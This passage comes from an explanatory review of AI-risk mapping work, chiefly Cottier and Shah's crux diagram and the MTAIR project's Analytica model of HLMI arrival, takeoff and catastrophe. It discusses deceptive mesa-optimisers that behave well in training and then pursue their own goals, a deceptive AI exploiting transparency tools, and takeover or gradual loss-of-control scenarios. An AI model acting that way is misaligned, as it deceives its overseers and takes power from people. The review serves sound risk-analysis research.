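| ML scales to AGI? | Whether safety work on current machine learning (ML) will apply to the most dangerous systems | Relevance "seems to depend strongly" on it |
| Broad basin for corrigibility? | Whether an AI that tries to help its overseer will tend to correct small errors in its own alignment | How much more theory this needs is "a key source of disagreement" |
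| Inconspicuous failure? | Whether people could see a catastrophe coming | A key part of many people's models, above all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
| Discontinuity to AGI? | Whether there will be time to correct course | Apparently the most debated, with support falling in recent years |

All of this rests on Cottier and Shah's reading of the literature and on comments from eight people who saw drafts, including Drexler. They ran no survey and assigned no probabilities. For example, they said that support for a discontinuity had fallen significantly, but they didn't know whether people had changed their minds or new people had joined the field. For a first attempt at sorting out a scattered debate, this kind of expert judgment is reasonable evidence that a question matters, but much weaker evidence of how much it matters compared with the others.

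Their cruxes also concern which research to do, rather than how likely a catastrophe is. The map separates two researchers at "Agentive AGI?" if one expects a rogue agent and the other expects creeping failure, even if both put the risk at 20%. Two others who both answer Yes and work on proofs would appear in complete agreement, even if one forecasts 5% because they expect the proofs to succeed and the other forecasts 90% because they don't.

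Yes and No answers also leave out how confident a person is. Someone who thinks agentive AGI is 55% likely takes the same branch as someone at 95%, and the opposite branch from someone at 45%.

### Objections in the comments

One commenter asked why an arrow ran from agentive AI to the box "humans are economically outcompeted" rather than to "target loading fails", which seemed more natural. (Target loading means finding a procedure that makes an AI behave as intended.) The author who replied, a few months after drawing the diagram, wasn't sure of the original reason but offered a new one: AIs that outcompete people are in some sense optimising against them, and goal-directedness makes that worse. The author added that the link from agentive AI to "target loading fails" wasn't strong enough to fit the diagram's "clutter budget".

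Cottier and Shah sensibly leave some arrows out of their diagram to keep it readable, so a missing arrow might mean that two ideas are unrelated or only that there was no space. In a Bayesian network, leaving out an arrow is a claim that neither node directly influences the other, and the calculations rely on it.

In October 2021, a commenter ran into this problem while rebuilding the diagram in belief-network software so as to add numbers. The diagram had no arrow from "ML scales to AGI" to "Many powerful AIs", which seemed an obvious omission. The only arrow from comprehensive AI services went to a box about a more secure context for AGI, though the commenter thought that good AI tools should also help people correct course. "Creeping failure" and "Inconspicuous failure" overlapped heavily in meaning but were far apart on the diagram. The commenter then had second thoughts about reworking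 someone else's diagram without talking to them first.

Other objections were about the map's scope, which includes AI accidents but not misuse or structural risks, such as AI making nuclear war more likely. One author agreed that those risks deserved similar maps, but explained that the focus on accidents was partly due to personal interest and that there seemed to be too little writing on the other risks to map. The commenter accepted that there was less to summarise but still wanted the post to state its limits more clearly.

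The omission of social factors is more serious. The same commenter proposed adding a crux about whether AI developers will be careful by default. Shah reportedly thought they would be, because researchers would fix safety problems properly and extinction would be as bad for AI institutions as for everyone else. The commenter had the impression that many people at MIRI expected developers to patch over problems instead. The author replied that this "seems like a real crux" and would be a good addition. So the map Shah helped make left out one of his own reasons for optimism, which was also a likely source of his disagreement with MIRI.

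The map is also missing timelines. If AGI is close, a researcher might choose to work on current machine learning because proofs would take too long, whatever they think about agents. The reply was that the authors hadn't tried to cover timelines fully or designed the diagram to tell people what to work on. They meant it as a starting point and an example, and the *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) later built on it.

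*Resources for AI Alignment Cartography* had a more practical aim. Its author wanted to know which results would make a line of research irrelevant, and whether partly solving a problem would help. In a comment, the author wrote that such questions were hard to answer from the diagram alone, although a reader could piece the answers together from the notes and the works they cite.

### Two of the hypotheses since 2019

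The answer to "ML scales to AGI?", which was in dispute in 2019, now looks much closer to a Yes. *What goals will AIs have?* takes it as a premise, beginning with a scenario in which AGI-level systems appear around 2027, built with something like current methods, and then discussing what goals those systems would have. The scenario adds large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good outcomes, but Cottier and Shah already counted reinforcement learning as part of contemporary machine learning. It also adds recurrence, which would let a model carry internal states forward without putting them into words. Cottier and Shah foresaw borderline cases like this, where it is unclear whether a change of method is fundamental.

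The evidence on agents is harder to interpret. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, argues that the transition to a world of AI agents has already begun, with systems that drive vehicles, trade in financial markets and help control industrial processes. It adds that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action, and that it can't stop to consult a human when it has a split second to avoid an accident. These reasons for building agents support a Yes to "Incentive for agentive AGI?", at least for agents in the everyday sense.

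But a driverless taxi performs one service; it isn't a single agent pursuing a goal without limit. Drexler also includes agents as one class of product among many. Both sides of the 2019 argument can therefore cite today's agents as support. The scenario in *What goals will AIs have?* is harder to reconcile with Drexler's view, because its language-model agents are trained on a wide range of tasks, some of them long, which looks more like integration than a collection of specialists.

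Keep The Future Human, an essay and campaign website, treats answering No to "Agentive AGI?" as a choice. It argues that people should turn away from AGI and could get almost everything they want from "Tool AI", meaning AI that stays under human control. Someone could agree with that and still predict that companies will build agentive AGI. On Cottier and Shah's map, this person would have to answer Yes, alongside people who welcome agentive AGI. An influence diagram could distinguish these two positions by giving the choice its own decision node.

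## The MTAIR map of arrival, takeoff and catastrophe

Cottier later worked on a much larger map for the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, which planned to add probabilities to it eventually. The project began at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory under the title "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?". The laboratory funded it for one year, with help from outside volunteers, who then continued with support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement. David Manheim, Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Aryeh Englander of the laboratory led the project. Eth's institute funded his work, and Englander continued under a grant from the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy.

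The team published a preliminary map in a series of posts in 2021 and summarized the work in a June 2022 report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*. According to the opening page of the series, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the team wanted readers' comments as a form of expert elicitation. The map's structure came mostly from the literature and the team's own understanding of it, with feedback from outside researchers. No expert had yet supplied probabilities, which the team planned to collect later.

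Most of the map concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The team defined HLMI as machines that can, individually or collectively, do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do, or quickly learn to do them. Because of the word "collectively", Drexler's collection of specialised services would count as HLMI.

### Reading the diagrams

The team built the map in Analytica, a commercial program for building decision models. A plain oval or rounded box is a variable, which can be a hypothesis or a quantity. A box with a bold outline is a module, which opens to show a smaller diagram. A name in italics marks an alias, a copy of a node that belongs elsewhere in the map. Small squares stand for AND, OR and NOT.

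An arrow from A to B means that information about A changes the estimate of B, whether or not A causes B. For example, an arrow runs from the arrival date of HLMI to the number of breakthroughs still needed, although the breakthroughs are what would bring HLMI about. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a 2021 post by Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth, says it is fine if this feels "backwards". The inference is sound, because if HLMI is five years away, few breakthroughs can be left. But the calculation only runs forward along the arrows, so changing the number of breakthroughs changes the chance of a sudden jump in capability without changing the arrival date.

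The map also has no loops, so it can't show AI raising economic output, which then pays for more AI. The team listed this feedback among the effects it had left out.

The outline below shows the main modules and a few of the arrows between them.

```
Analogies and general priors --+
Hardware and AI progress ------+--> Arrival of HLMI --> Takeoff

|                |
Learned optimisation --+                  v                v
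Safety research -------+--------> Misaligned HLMI --> Takeover or

loss of control
```

### Analogies and general priors

Many of the disputes on the map depend on how hard it is to make an AI slightly more intelligent once it is near the human level. Yudkowsky interprets human evolution as a massive gain in ability under constant selection for intelligence, and expects AI to improve in a sudden burst. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, rejects that reading of evolution and expects continuous change. The team thought that an unstated belief about the difficulty of each improvement connected each man's view of evolution to his forecast, so they gave this belief its own node.

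The module has four outputs:

- whether small improvements in intelligence are difficult around HLMI
- whether they become exponentially harder, or worse, beyond it
- whether intelligence has a practical upper limit not far above the human level
- whether progress depends mainly on the intelligence already achieved, or on something slower, such as physical experiments

Evidence comes from human evolution, machine learning, human culture, the history of AI and the brain. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, argued that if machine learning advanced in leaps, a few breakthrough papers would attract a disproportionate share of citations. If citations are no more concentrated in machine learning than in other fields, improvements are probably hard to make. Yudkowsky, by contrast, argued that the human genome is too small to describe a complicated brain. One reader objected that the limit on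 the brain's complexity could still be quite high, because the environment can supply much of the information.

The map also includes general views about intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks all intelligence is so specialised that it makes little sense to compare minds on a single scale. If he is right, the idea of an AI far above the human level loses much of its meaning. The map represents this as an upper limit on intelligence.

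The team used a naive Bayes classifier to combine the evidence on difficulty. The classifier starts with the odds that improvements are easy and multiplies them by a ratio for each piece of evidence. As an invented example, suppose the odds start at even, and the human neocortex has a 0.6 chance of being uniform if improvements are easy and a 0.3 chance if they are hard. Learning that it is uniform doubles the odds, raising the probability of easy improvements from 50% to 67%. Someone only 70% sure that it is uniform would end up at 58%.

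This is one of the best ideas in the map because it separates disagreement about whether a claim about the brain is true from disagreement about how much we could infer about AI from it. People often confuse the two. Neuroscientists can help with the first but may have no special expertise on the second.

The classifier is "naive" because it treats the pieces of evidence as independent once we know whether improvements are easy. Some of them clearly overlap. The machine-learning evidence includes the success of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and the historical evidence includes the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat hand-crafted ones. GPT-3 is an example of that lesson. If each of these two items triples the odds, the classifier goes from 50% to 90%, but if they are the same piece of evidence, it should only reach 75%.

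One reader pointed out that people with similar forecasts could give opposite answers to a node about whether machine learning exhibits easy improvements. Someone who thinks researchers have already found the key insight would say yes, while someone who thinks it is still to come would call today's methods a dead end and say no, even though both expect fast progress once researchers have it. A team member replied that a later module handles breakthroughs in more detail and that a single big insight is only one way for improvements to be easy. The reader still wanted the node to specify whether it meant today's machine learning or the kind used in HLMI. That would be a clear improvement, because a "no" from someone who thinks the insight is still to come currently counts as evidence against their own forecast.

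### When HLMI arrives

The arrival date depends partly on how much computing power, or compute, a project can buy, which the map calculates by dividing the project's budget by the price of compute. The price falls until the current way of making chips runs out of improvements, and then falls at a new, uncertain rate that might end in any year. The budget starts in 2021 at the cost of the most expensive AI project by then. A race between companies would raise it to a share of the world economy similar to technology firms' research budgets, and a large government project would raise it to about 1% of the richest country's GDP, as with the Apollo and Manhattan projects.

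The map's inside view, an estimate from a step-by-step account of the case, covers seven ways to build HLMI.

| Path | Compute needed | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms | Enough to rerun evolution, with shortcuts | An environment that selects for intelligence |
| Current deep learning, with ordinary improvements | A weighted mix of five estimates | Enough suitable data |
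| Statistical and symbolic AI combined | The deep-learning figure, adjusted up or down | Symbolic methods that work |
| Methods from cognitive science | About what a brain uses while growing up | A better understanding of how people think and learn |
| Brain emulation | Depends on how finely the brain must be copied | Scanning, neuroscience, a simulated body and public acceptance |
| Brain-like components in a new arrangement | About what a brain uses while growing up | Neuroscience |
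| Anything else | Not specified | A method nobody has proposed yet |

Four of the five estimates, called anchors, come from Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines. The simplest, the human lifetime anchor, multiplies the brain's 86 billion neurons by the computation each performs in a year and by 18 years of childhood. It then adds a factor for what evolution had already built in at birth. The other four use the whole of evolution, the size of the genome, scaled-up neural networks, and the trend in deep learning's performance on benchmarks.

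Each path succeeds when its last requirement is in place, and HLMI arrives when the earliest path succeeds:

arrival date = the earliest, over all paths, of (the latest date among that path's requirements)

The team noticed that this formula introduces two biases, because the earliest of several uncertain dates tends to have been estimated too early and the latest too late. They didn't know which bias was larger and left both in.

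The outside view instead uses the record of similar cases. The team adapted a method from the researcher Tom Davidson, in which the chance that HLMI arrives in a given year is

P = 1 / (Y + m)

Here Y is the number of years people have tried without success, and m reflects how long such problems usually take to solve. P falls as Y grows, because more years without success suggest a harder problem.

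To illustrate, the team used three ambitious scientific projects: nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer. Two succeeded in a combined 88 years of effort, a success rate of about 2.3% a year, which gives an m of 44. AI research began in earnest in 1956, so the chance for 2022 was 1 / (66 + 44), or 0.9%. The other comparison, with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, counts from 1840 and gives 1 / (182 + 143), or 0.3%.

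Carrying the formula forward gives a 21% chance of HLMI by the end of 2050 on the first comparison and 8% on the second. The chance reaches 50% in about 2130 and 2345 respectively. The team called its three-project example "dubious", and a different list of projects would change the results a lot. Another version, for people who think hardware drives progress, counts doublings of compute instead of years and could give much earlier dates.

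A third approach extrapolates the share of work that machines have automated, or progress across the subfields of AI. The map then averages all the approaches, weighting each by how well that kind of forecast has worked for other technologies. It can also move the date later for people who think AI would already be causing more disruption if HLMI were close.

This averaging causes a problem for later modules, which require the kind of HLMI that arrives as an input. The software runs the model many times with random inputs and picks one forecasting method in each run, but only the inside view specifies the kind of HLMI. The team asked readers to suggest how to handle the other runs.

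Readers also questioned the list of paths. One thought it had missed "brain imitation learning", in which a neural network learns to predict recordings of human brain activity and picks up some of the brain's methods. A team member said this belonged under other methods, called that a "cop-out answer", and admitted that the model wasn't good at handling approaches that fall between two paths. Another reader objected to treating symbolic AI as the opposite of the bitter lesson, since an algorithm could build a huge symbolic model from raw data with no hand-crafting. The team member agreed that this was possible, though less common in practice. That weakens the map's arrow from the bitter lesson to doubts about the hybrid path.

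### From evolution to an arrival date

Suppose two people disagree about how hard it was for evolution to produce human-level intelligence. One thinks that animals with neurons will usually evolve it eventually, while the other thinks there was a "hard step" that almost no planet with simple animals gets past. Our own existence can't settle the disagreement, because we could only have evolved on a planet that got past any such step, however rare those planets are.

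On the map, the hard step can affect the arrival date in two ways. If Earth's environment was unusual, AI developers will struggle to find training environments or data that produce general intelligence, which the team called the "hard paths hypothesis". This difficulty would delay both the evolutionary path and the deep-learning path, since deep learning also needs the right data. If Earth was instead ordinary but lucky, repeating evolution takes more compute. The map then multiplies the evolutionary anchor by the number of Earth-like planets that evolve something like a jellyfish for every one that produces a technological species.

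If that factor is 1,000, the project needs about ten more doublings of compute, which adds 20 years to the evolutionary path if compute doubles every two years. The evolutionary anchor is also one of the five estimates in the deep-learning path, where the delay depends on how the estimates are averaged. Suppose the anchor has a weight of 10% and is far larger than the other four. Averaging the raw amounts of compute would make the result depend almost entirely on the anchor, so the delay would still be nearly 20 years. Averaging their logarithms would only about double the requirement, which adds two years.

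The delay may also disappear. If brain emulation comes first, the dates of slower paths don't matter, and the comparison with nuclear energy and the internet doesn't involve evolution. So two people can disagree strongly about evolution and still get nearly the same arrival date.

One reader argued with the team about this point, suggesting that intelligent species might have evolved several times without leaving any trace, because they lacked hands or some other requirement for technology. That would mean evolution was less lucky than it seems, and HLMI would need less compute. A team member thought this very unlikely, because intelligence and dexterity each make the other more useful and so should evolve together. The fossil record of birds and mammals also shows a gradual rise in maximum intelligence, with no obvious place for an earlier peak. And it would take more than ten unrelated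 species to cut the compute requirement by a factor of ten. But the team member agreed that some of Earth's obstacles, such as an unstable climate, wouldn't affect engineers running a simulation.

That exchange is a good example of how the map can make a vague disagreement specific. The two began by differing about evolution and ended with a number, the count of earlier intelligent species, and a rule for how much that count would matter.

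### Evidence on arrival since 2021

Several arrival nodes now have direct evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put this length at about an hour for the best models of March 2025 and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has been faster since then. These measurements bear on the node for extrapolating AI progress.

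It also bears on a node about training compute. Some of the anchors assume that training an AI for tasks 100 times as long takes about 100 times the compute. The team doubted this, because someone who can write a 10-page book probably needs much less than 100 times the training to write a 1,000-page one. If training compute has grown more slowly than METR's task lengths, the team was right to doubt the assumption, and those anchors are too high.

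Another node concerns whether AI will speed up AI research before HLMI exists. It fairly clearly will, since AI developers now use AI agents for a growing share of their own research, but the size of the effect is still an open question. The range of work AI must master to count as HLMI also still matters. METR's tasks are largely about software, while HLMI must also cover the work of managers and company founders.

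### Takeoff

Takeoff here means the transition from AI just below HLMI to superintelligence. Martin and Eth distinguished two ways it could be sudden. One is a discontinuity, a jump in capability around HLMI that doesn't involve AI improving itself. This might happen because only a few breakthroughs remain, so the last one is a big step, or because a final piece makes everything else work. For example, an emulated brain that is 99% complete would probably have far less than 99% of a brain's abilities.

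An intelligence explosion happens when AI speeds up AI research so much that progress becomes extremely rapid. On the map, this requires three conditions: improvements must not become exponentially harder, intelligence must not have an upper limit near the human level, and progress must not depend on anything slower than thought. AI could also cause an explosion through hardware, by designing better chips that run more AIs, which then design more chips.

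The team summarised what it understood to be the public views of three well-known participants, along with those of a general sceptic.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth after HLMI | Accelerates with no significant pauses | Accelerates, with doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles over years or longer |
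| Many comparable HLMI systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The growth in the first two columns is roughly hyperbolic, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If doublings took 8 years, then 4, then 2 and so on, any number of them would fit into 16 years, and only physical limits could end the process.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an explosion, but disagree about whether there will be a discontinuity and whether many HLMI systems will coexist. In the map, the second disagreement largely results from the first, because whichever project reaches a discontinuity first will probably leave the others behind. The discontinuity in turn depends on whether improvements are difficult around HLMI, so most of their dispute traces back to that one node, which the analogies feed into. This is the map's clearest account of where two experts disagree, though it relies on the team's reading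 of them.

If no explosion happens, the map estimates the new rate of economic growth from earlier transitions. The Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions each sped up growth so much that a third, similar jump would make the economy double within days or weeks. The map then adjusts this estimate according to how easy it is to improve HLMI.

A long comment below *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, written in the team's voice, describes the module's weaknesses. The most important is that the module treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as the same thing. In the comment's example, a language model's accuracy on some test rises from 99% to 99.9%. This might look like steady progress on a chart of accuracy, but the better model might be able to plan a year ahead instead of a day, and therefore run a company instead of writing news articles. Two experts could agree about what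 such a model can do and still give opposite answers to the discontinuity node.

The comment also pointed out that the node on slower processes needed much more detail, because people disagree about which physical steps AI could speed up. The module left out a third route to an explosion, in which better software and better hardware would be enough only in combination. It also included little about regulation and slow politics, which could hold back economic growth even while AI improved quickly.

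### Learned optimisation

Cottier and Shah gave "Mesa-optimisation?" a single box, which Cottier expanded into a full module in *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* (2021). A mesa-optimiser is a learned program that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. For example, if developers train an AI to find its way out of mazes where every door, including the exit, is red, it might learn to look for red doors. In a new maze, it would search just as skilfully, but for red doors instead of the exit.

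On the map, this kind of failure requires four things:

1. HLMI contains a mesa-optimiser.
2. Its goal matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere.
3. The mismatch is bad enough to be unsafe.
4. People fail to stop its deployment.

People disagree most about the first and third. One argument for the first is that a program able to search will cope better with new situations than one that relies on fixed habits. A sceptic can answer that HLMI might consist of many programs, each finely tuned to one domain. Only two nodes feed into the second, because Cottier hadn't seen much debate about it.

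The third depends heavily on deception. Cottier compared a deceptive AI to a trial employee who works hard only to get the job and then does the minimum. The alternative is an employee who really wants to do what the company wants and keeps trying to find out what that is. One argument that deception is more likely is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to behave well during training, whereas a helpful AI's goal must point at exactly the right thing. But the deceptive AI must also care about what happens after training and understand that training will end. It was very uncertain whether ordinary training methods produce such systems.

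Deception makes a system less safe and harder to catch, so it affects both the third and fourth steps. Suppose half of the mismatched systems are deceptive. Of those, 90% are unsafe, and people fail to stop 80% of the unsafe ones. For non-deceptive systems, the figures are 30% and 20%. The chance that a mismatched system is unsafe and gets deployed is then 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 39%. Averaging each step separately would give only 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. A separate node for deception avoids this mistake, which is easy to make when an expert estimates the four steps one at a time.

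The module relies mainly on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper and series of posts. Cottier considered responses and other perspectives but didn't model them explicitly. A critic who thinks the idea of a mesa-optimiser is confused can therefore only assign a low probability to the first step, and can't record the reason in the map.

### Safety research

The team described its module on safety research as much less finished than the others. The module covers three approaches, one of which is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). IDA uses several copies of an AI to help a person supervise the training of a stronger one, then repeats the process. On the map, IDA succeeds if the research is ready before HLMI arrives, the resulting systems can compete with less safe ones, and the best possible solutions to the training objective do what people intend. To compete, the systems must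 be affordable to train, run about as well as their rivals, and be able to reach any level of capability.

The second approach is MIRI's work on the foundations of reliable agents. The team tried to model a disagreement about whether this work is valuable and found that the participants didn't agree on what they were disagreeing about, which is an extreme case of structural disagreement. The team described three possible versions of the debate, but the discussion that followed didn't settle which was right. The map uses a much simpler substitute, in which the research has to be possible and finish in time.

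The third approach, transparency research, tries to make the inner workings of AI systems understandable. Transparency tools can help several other approaches, so this one didn't fit the module's design, which gives each approach a separate route to success. The tools do appear in the learned-optimisation module, where they might help people detect deception. Cottier noted that they might also make things worse, if a deceptive AI learned to exploit their weaknesses and people trusted the tools.

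The team asked readers which questions their own research depended on. One reader, who studied how to control AI that learns like the human brain, replied that the work was mainly useful if people built that kind of HLMI before any other. The reader said they chose the topic because it seemed likely to matter and few people were working on it, not because such AI might be easier to align. This researcher's crux was the type of HLMI, which is a node in the arrival module, rather than the arrival date or the size of the risk.

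### Misaligned HLMI and loss of control

In *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* (2021), Cottier, Eth and Martin described the map's final outputs. In the map, HLMI is misaligned if it arrives, nobody has aligned it in advance, and people can't correct it as they go. Correction is harder if takeoff is fast or if the AI conceals what it is doing.

Misalignment leads to a takeover if one project, or a coalition of them, gains a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. Nobody knows how large a lead that takes. As an upper bound, the authors used a project that grows until it accounts for more than half of the world economy. A project that starts at a thousandth the size of the rest of the economy needs about ten doublings to catch up if the rest doesn't grow. At Hanson's fastest doubling times, a few weeks, that would take less than a year. If each doubling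 took two years, as a sceptic might expect, the project would have to stay ahead for 20 years. But the authors pointed out that manipulation could work with a much smaller share of the economy, since Hitler gained power in Germany without owning half of its economy.

If nobody gains such an advantage, the map has three ways for humanity to lose control gradually or collectively:

- Many HLMI systems pursue imperfect versions of what people want, until civilisation goes irreversibly off course.
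- Many misaligned systems seek influence and together take power from people.
- The systems do what their owners want, but competition between the owners destroys most of what people value.

The last of these can happen without misalignment, so the map is much broader than Barrett and Baum's fault tree, in which every catastrophe involves a single dominant AI with unsafe goals.

The MTAIR report acknowledges that this part of the map uses more black-and-white logic than is justified, ignores the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control, and leaves out worlds where only some HLMI systems are aligned.

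### From agents to catastrophe

When the team introduced the map, it gave an example of how disagreements connect. Whether HLMI is an agent affects whether it will try to modify itself or design a successor. Whether it could succeed at either helps determine the chance of a very fast takeoff, which affects the chance of catastrophe.

The detailed modules don't follow this example. The map has three conditions for an intelligence explosion, and none of them is being an agent. This is probably an improvement. HLMI can do almost any economically relevant task, including AI research, so people could tell it to improve AI even if it had no goals of its own. Drexler's services would improve themselves this way.

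Being an agent matters later, because an agent is more likely to seek influence as a means to its goals. The map brings this together with the speed of takeoff at the end:

```
Takeover by misaligned HLMI
  AND
   |-- The lead project gains a decisive advantage
   |      more likely with: fast takeoff, influence-seeking
   |-- The lead project is misaligned
          more likely with: fast takeoff, influence-seeking,
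                            failed safety research
```

Someone who expects a fast takeoff but no agents still has to consider that the people in charge of the leading project could use an obedient HLMI to seize power, and that their aims might be catastrophic. Someone who expects agents but a slow takeoff has less reason to fear a single dominant project, but still has to consider the three kinds of gradual or collective loss of control. The map shows that these two people worry about different events, but not which of them should worry more, because that depends on probabilities nobody had supplied.

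The module on whether HLMI will be an agent was also unfinished, and the team left it out of the series. Cottier and Shah had marked that question as their only "strong crux", so the larger map was weakest on the question that the smaller one had identified as the main disagreement.

### What worked and what was only drawn

| Part of the map | Formulas or numbers | Only drawn or planned |
|---|---|---|
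| Analogies and priors | Naive Bayes classifier for the two difficulty nodes | Expert estimates for the evidence |
| Arrival | Compute as budget divided by price; earliest path wins; weighted average of forecasting methods | Ranges for the anchors; final outside-view inputs; good models of the software for the hybrid and cognitive-science paths |
| Takeoff | A fixed chance, for each type of HLMI, that slightly too little hardware means much less capability | The number of remaining breakthroughs; the range for economic growth |
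| Learned optimisation | Four-step AND; naive Bayes for the analogies | Estimates of how easily training produces deception |
| Safety research | Three conditions for IDA | The dispute over foundational research; a separate route for transparency; other approaches |
| Misalignment and its outcomes | AND/OR logic; a threshold of half the world economy | Whether HLMI is an agent |

Even the working parts mostly used the team's own rough values. To estimate the chance of a new path to HLMI, for example, the team counted six methods proposed in the 65 years since 1956 and got about 9% a year. It hadn't decided how likely such a method was to succeed.

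One reader thought people had underrated the series because it was long and dense, and suggested an interactive website where anyone could enter their own numbers and see the results change. A team member replied that the software could already do this, and that the team had built a dashboard but hadn't shown it yet because the posts were about the map's structure. Editing the full model required an expensive licence, and the free version of Analytica ran only on Windows. Another reader later asked for a legible copy of the whole diagram, having found none in the posts or the 2022 report.

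## What MTAIR asked of experts and what it delivered

The MTAIR team planned to ask experts whether the map's nodes and arrows matched their own thinking, revise the map, and only then ask for probabilities. Software would turn these probabilities into forecasts by Monte Carlo sampling. It would run the model thousands of times with random values for the uncertain nodes and count how often each outcome occurred. If a catastrophe occurred in 700 of 10,000 runs, its estimated probability would be 7%.

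The numbers could come from one expert, a chosen subset or a weighted average, and users could replace any of them with their own. As with Bostrom and Goertzel, averaging the experts' numbers node by node gives a different answer from averaging their final forecasts. To show why the experts disagree, the software has to keep their numbers separate and compare them instead of averaging them.

### Why the team didn't start with numbers

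Many forecasting projects ask concrete questions whose answers will be known fairly soon. The team thought most questions about AI safety were neither concrete nor likely to be resolved soon. Asking when HLMI will arrive is unhelpful if respondents mean different things by the term, or if some reject the concept.

Mesa-optimisers were a harder case, because researchers dispute the definition and people who aren't already worried about them may be unable to give a useful answer. Suppose 20 worried researchers put the chance that mesa-optimisers emerge at 60%, and 80 others would say 10% if they understood the question. The average across all 100 would be 20%. If 70 of those 80 skip the question, the average of the remaining answers is 43%.

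The same problem came up later in a comment on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the 2023 article that introduced the project's quantitative model. The commenter, reporting on a workshop about the model, distinguishes between transformative AI, AGI and APS systems. Researchers define transformative AI by its effect on the world and AGI by its performance on tests. APS systems is Carlsmith's term for AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Researchers also disagree about the order in which the three will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably come before transformative AI, and perhaps before AGI, while Matthew Barnett expects AGI first. A forecast for one therefore can't simply be used as a forecast for another.

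The team hoped to separate disagreements about concepts from disagreements about quantities. To illustrate a disagreement about quantities, it imagined one expert who is 50% confident of superintelligence by 2030 and another who is 90% confident that it won't arrive before 2050. These forecasts conflict because the first implies at least a 50% chance of superintelligence before 2050, while the second implies at most 10%.

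The team's example of a conceptual disagreement was less clear. It listed three positions: AI will be aligned by default, at least some possible machine minds are misaligned, and vanishingly few potential AIs are aligned. The middle position is compatible with both of the others. The two extremes needn't conflict either, since someone could think almost all possible AIs are misaligned but ordinary training reliably finds one of the few that aren't. An interviewer would have to ask what each person meant before knowing whether they disagreed, which is a good argument for the team's approach.

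### Sorting cards

David Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble worked on the new elicitation methods. The one the team described in detail was pile sorting, which it adapted from sociology and anthropology. A session had four parts:

1. The interviewer gives the expert movable cards with terms related to AI and AI safety, and asks for a grouping that helps to make sense of them.
2. The expert sorts the cards while talking about reasons and doubts, and can add cards for missing terms.
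3. If a term belongs in several groups, the expert duplicates its card.
4. The interviewer asks why the expert grouped certain cards together, how they are related, and whether other people would agree.

The session produces a final arrangement of cards and the interviewer's notes on key questions and uncertainties. The team planned to compare these across sessions to find where the experts' concepts conflicted.

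MTAIR hadn't worked out how to summarise the card-sorting results except through long qualitative discussions. Existing methods of analysis mostly suit clearer questions and simpler sorting. For example, a researcher can count how many people put each pair of cards in the same pile, but the count is harder to interpret when people invent their own cards and put copies in several piles. The count also leaves out people's reasons. Two experts might both put "mesa-optimiser" next to "deception", one because a mesa-optimiser could have a motive to deceive, and the other because both ideas seem too speculative.

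The card piles also lacked the arrows the map needed, so the team would have had to get those from the conversation. Pile sorting seems useful for finding out whether people share a vocabulary, but weak for finding out which questions their forecasts depend on.

When the team described the method, they had tested it internally but not with outside experts. No results from outside experts seem to have appeared since. The abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* mentions "engagement with experts" but no elicited probabilities.

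Manheim was later one of many co-authors on a much larger elicitation, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026). In this three-round Delphi survey, conducted in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks on measures including the probability and severity of harm. The results rank the risks but don't supply the numbers missing from the MTAIR map.

### Who counts as an expert

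The team expected the relevant experts to vary by node. For disputes about definitions, it thought they were probably in AI safety and closely related fields. For other questions they might be machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists. It also wanted to put some questions to several groups, in case answers differed by field.

Asking a different specialist about each node is sensible for forecasting. It is less useful for explaining a disagreement, because a model that combines a biologist's answer about evolution with an engineer's answer about hardware doesn't represent any one person's whole view. To find out why two people disagree, an interviewer needs both of them to answer the question at every node, including those outside their expertise.

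That takes a lot of experts' time, and the team thought the best experts were often those leading the field, whose time was the most valuable. Detailed questions may still be worth the time. Jakub Krys, who has run elicitation workshops on AI risk, wrote that eliciting the parts of a detailed risk model worked better than asking directly for the overall risk. Krys treated it as a separate question whether the modeller can combine the answers reliably.

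The team was also undecided between domain experts, who might be better at proposing useful models, and generalist forecasters, who might be better at assigning them probabilities. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Valentin Meyer's 2025 thesis, describes a study by the Forecasting Research Institute that combined the two. Researchers interviewed experts to generate questions, then had eight superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, make forecasts conditional on the answers. The resulting questions that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative about human extinction from AI as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The sample is small, but the result supports the division of labour that the MTAIR team had considered.

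The same chapter describes a 2022 proposal by Gruetzemacher that could have followed the pile sorts. The modeller starts with a Bayesian network, removes the least relevant nodes, and turns the remaining cruxes into a short chain of questions for forecasters. One chain in the chapter's illustration includes the questions of whether China and the US cooperate on alignment and whether anyone solves the alignment problem.

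### How to record confidence

Two experts can both say 50% when one has strong evidence on each side and the other is guessing. The team considered several ways to record this difference.

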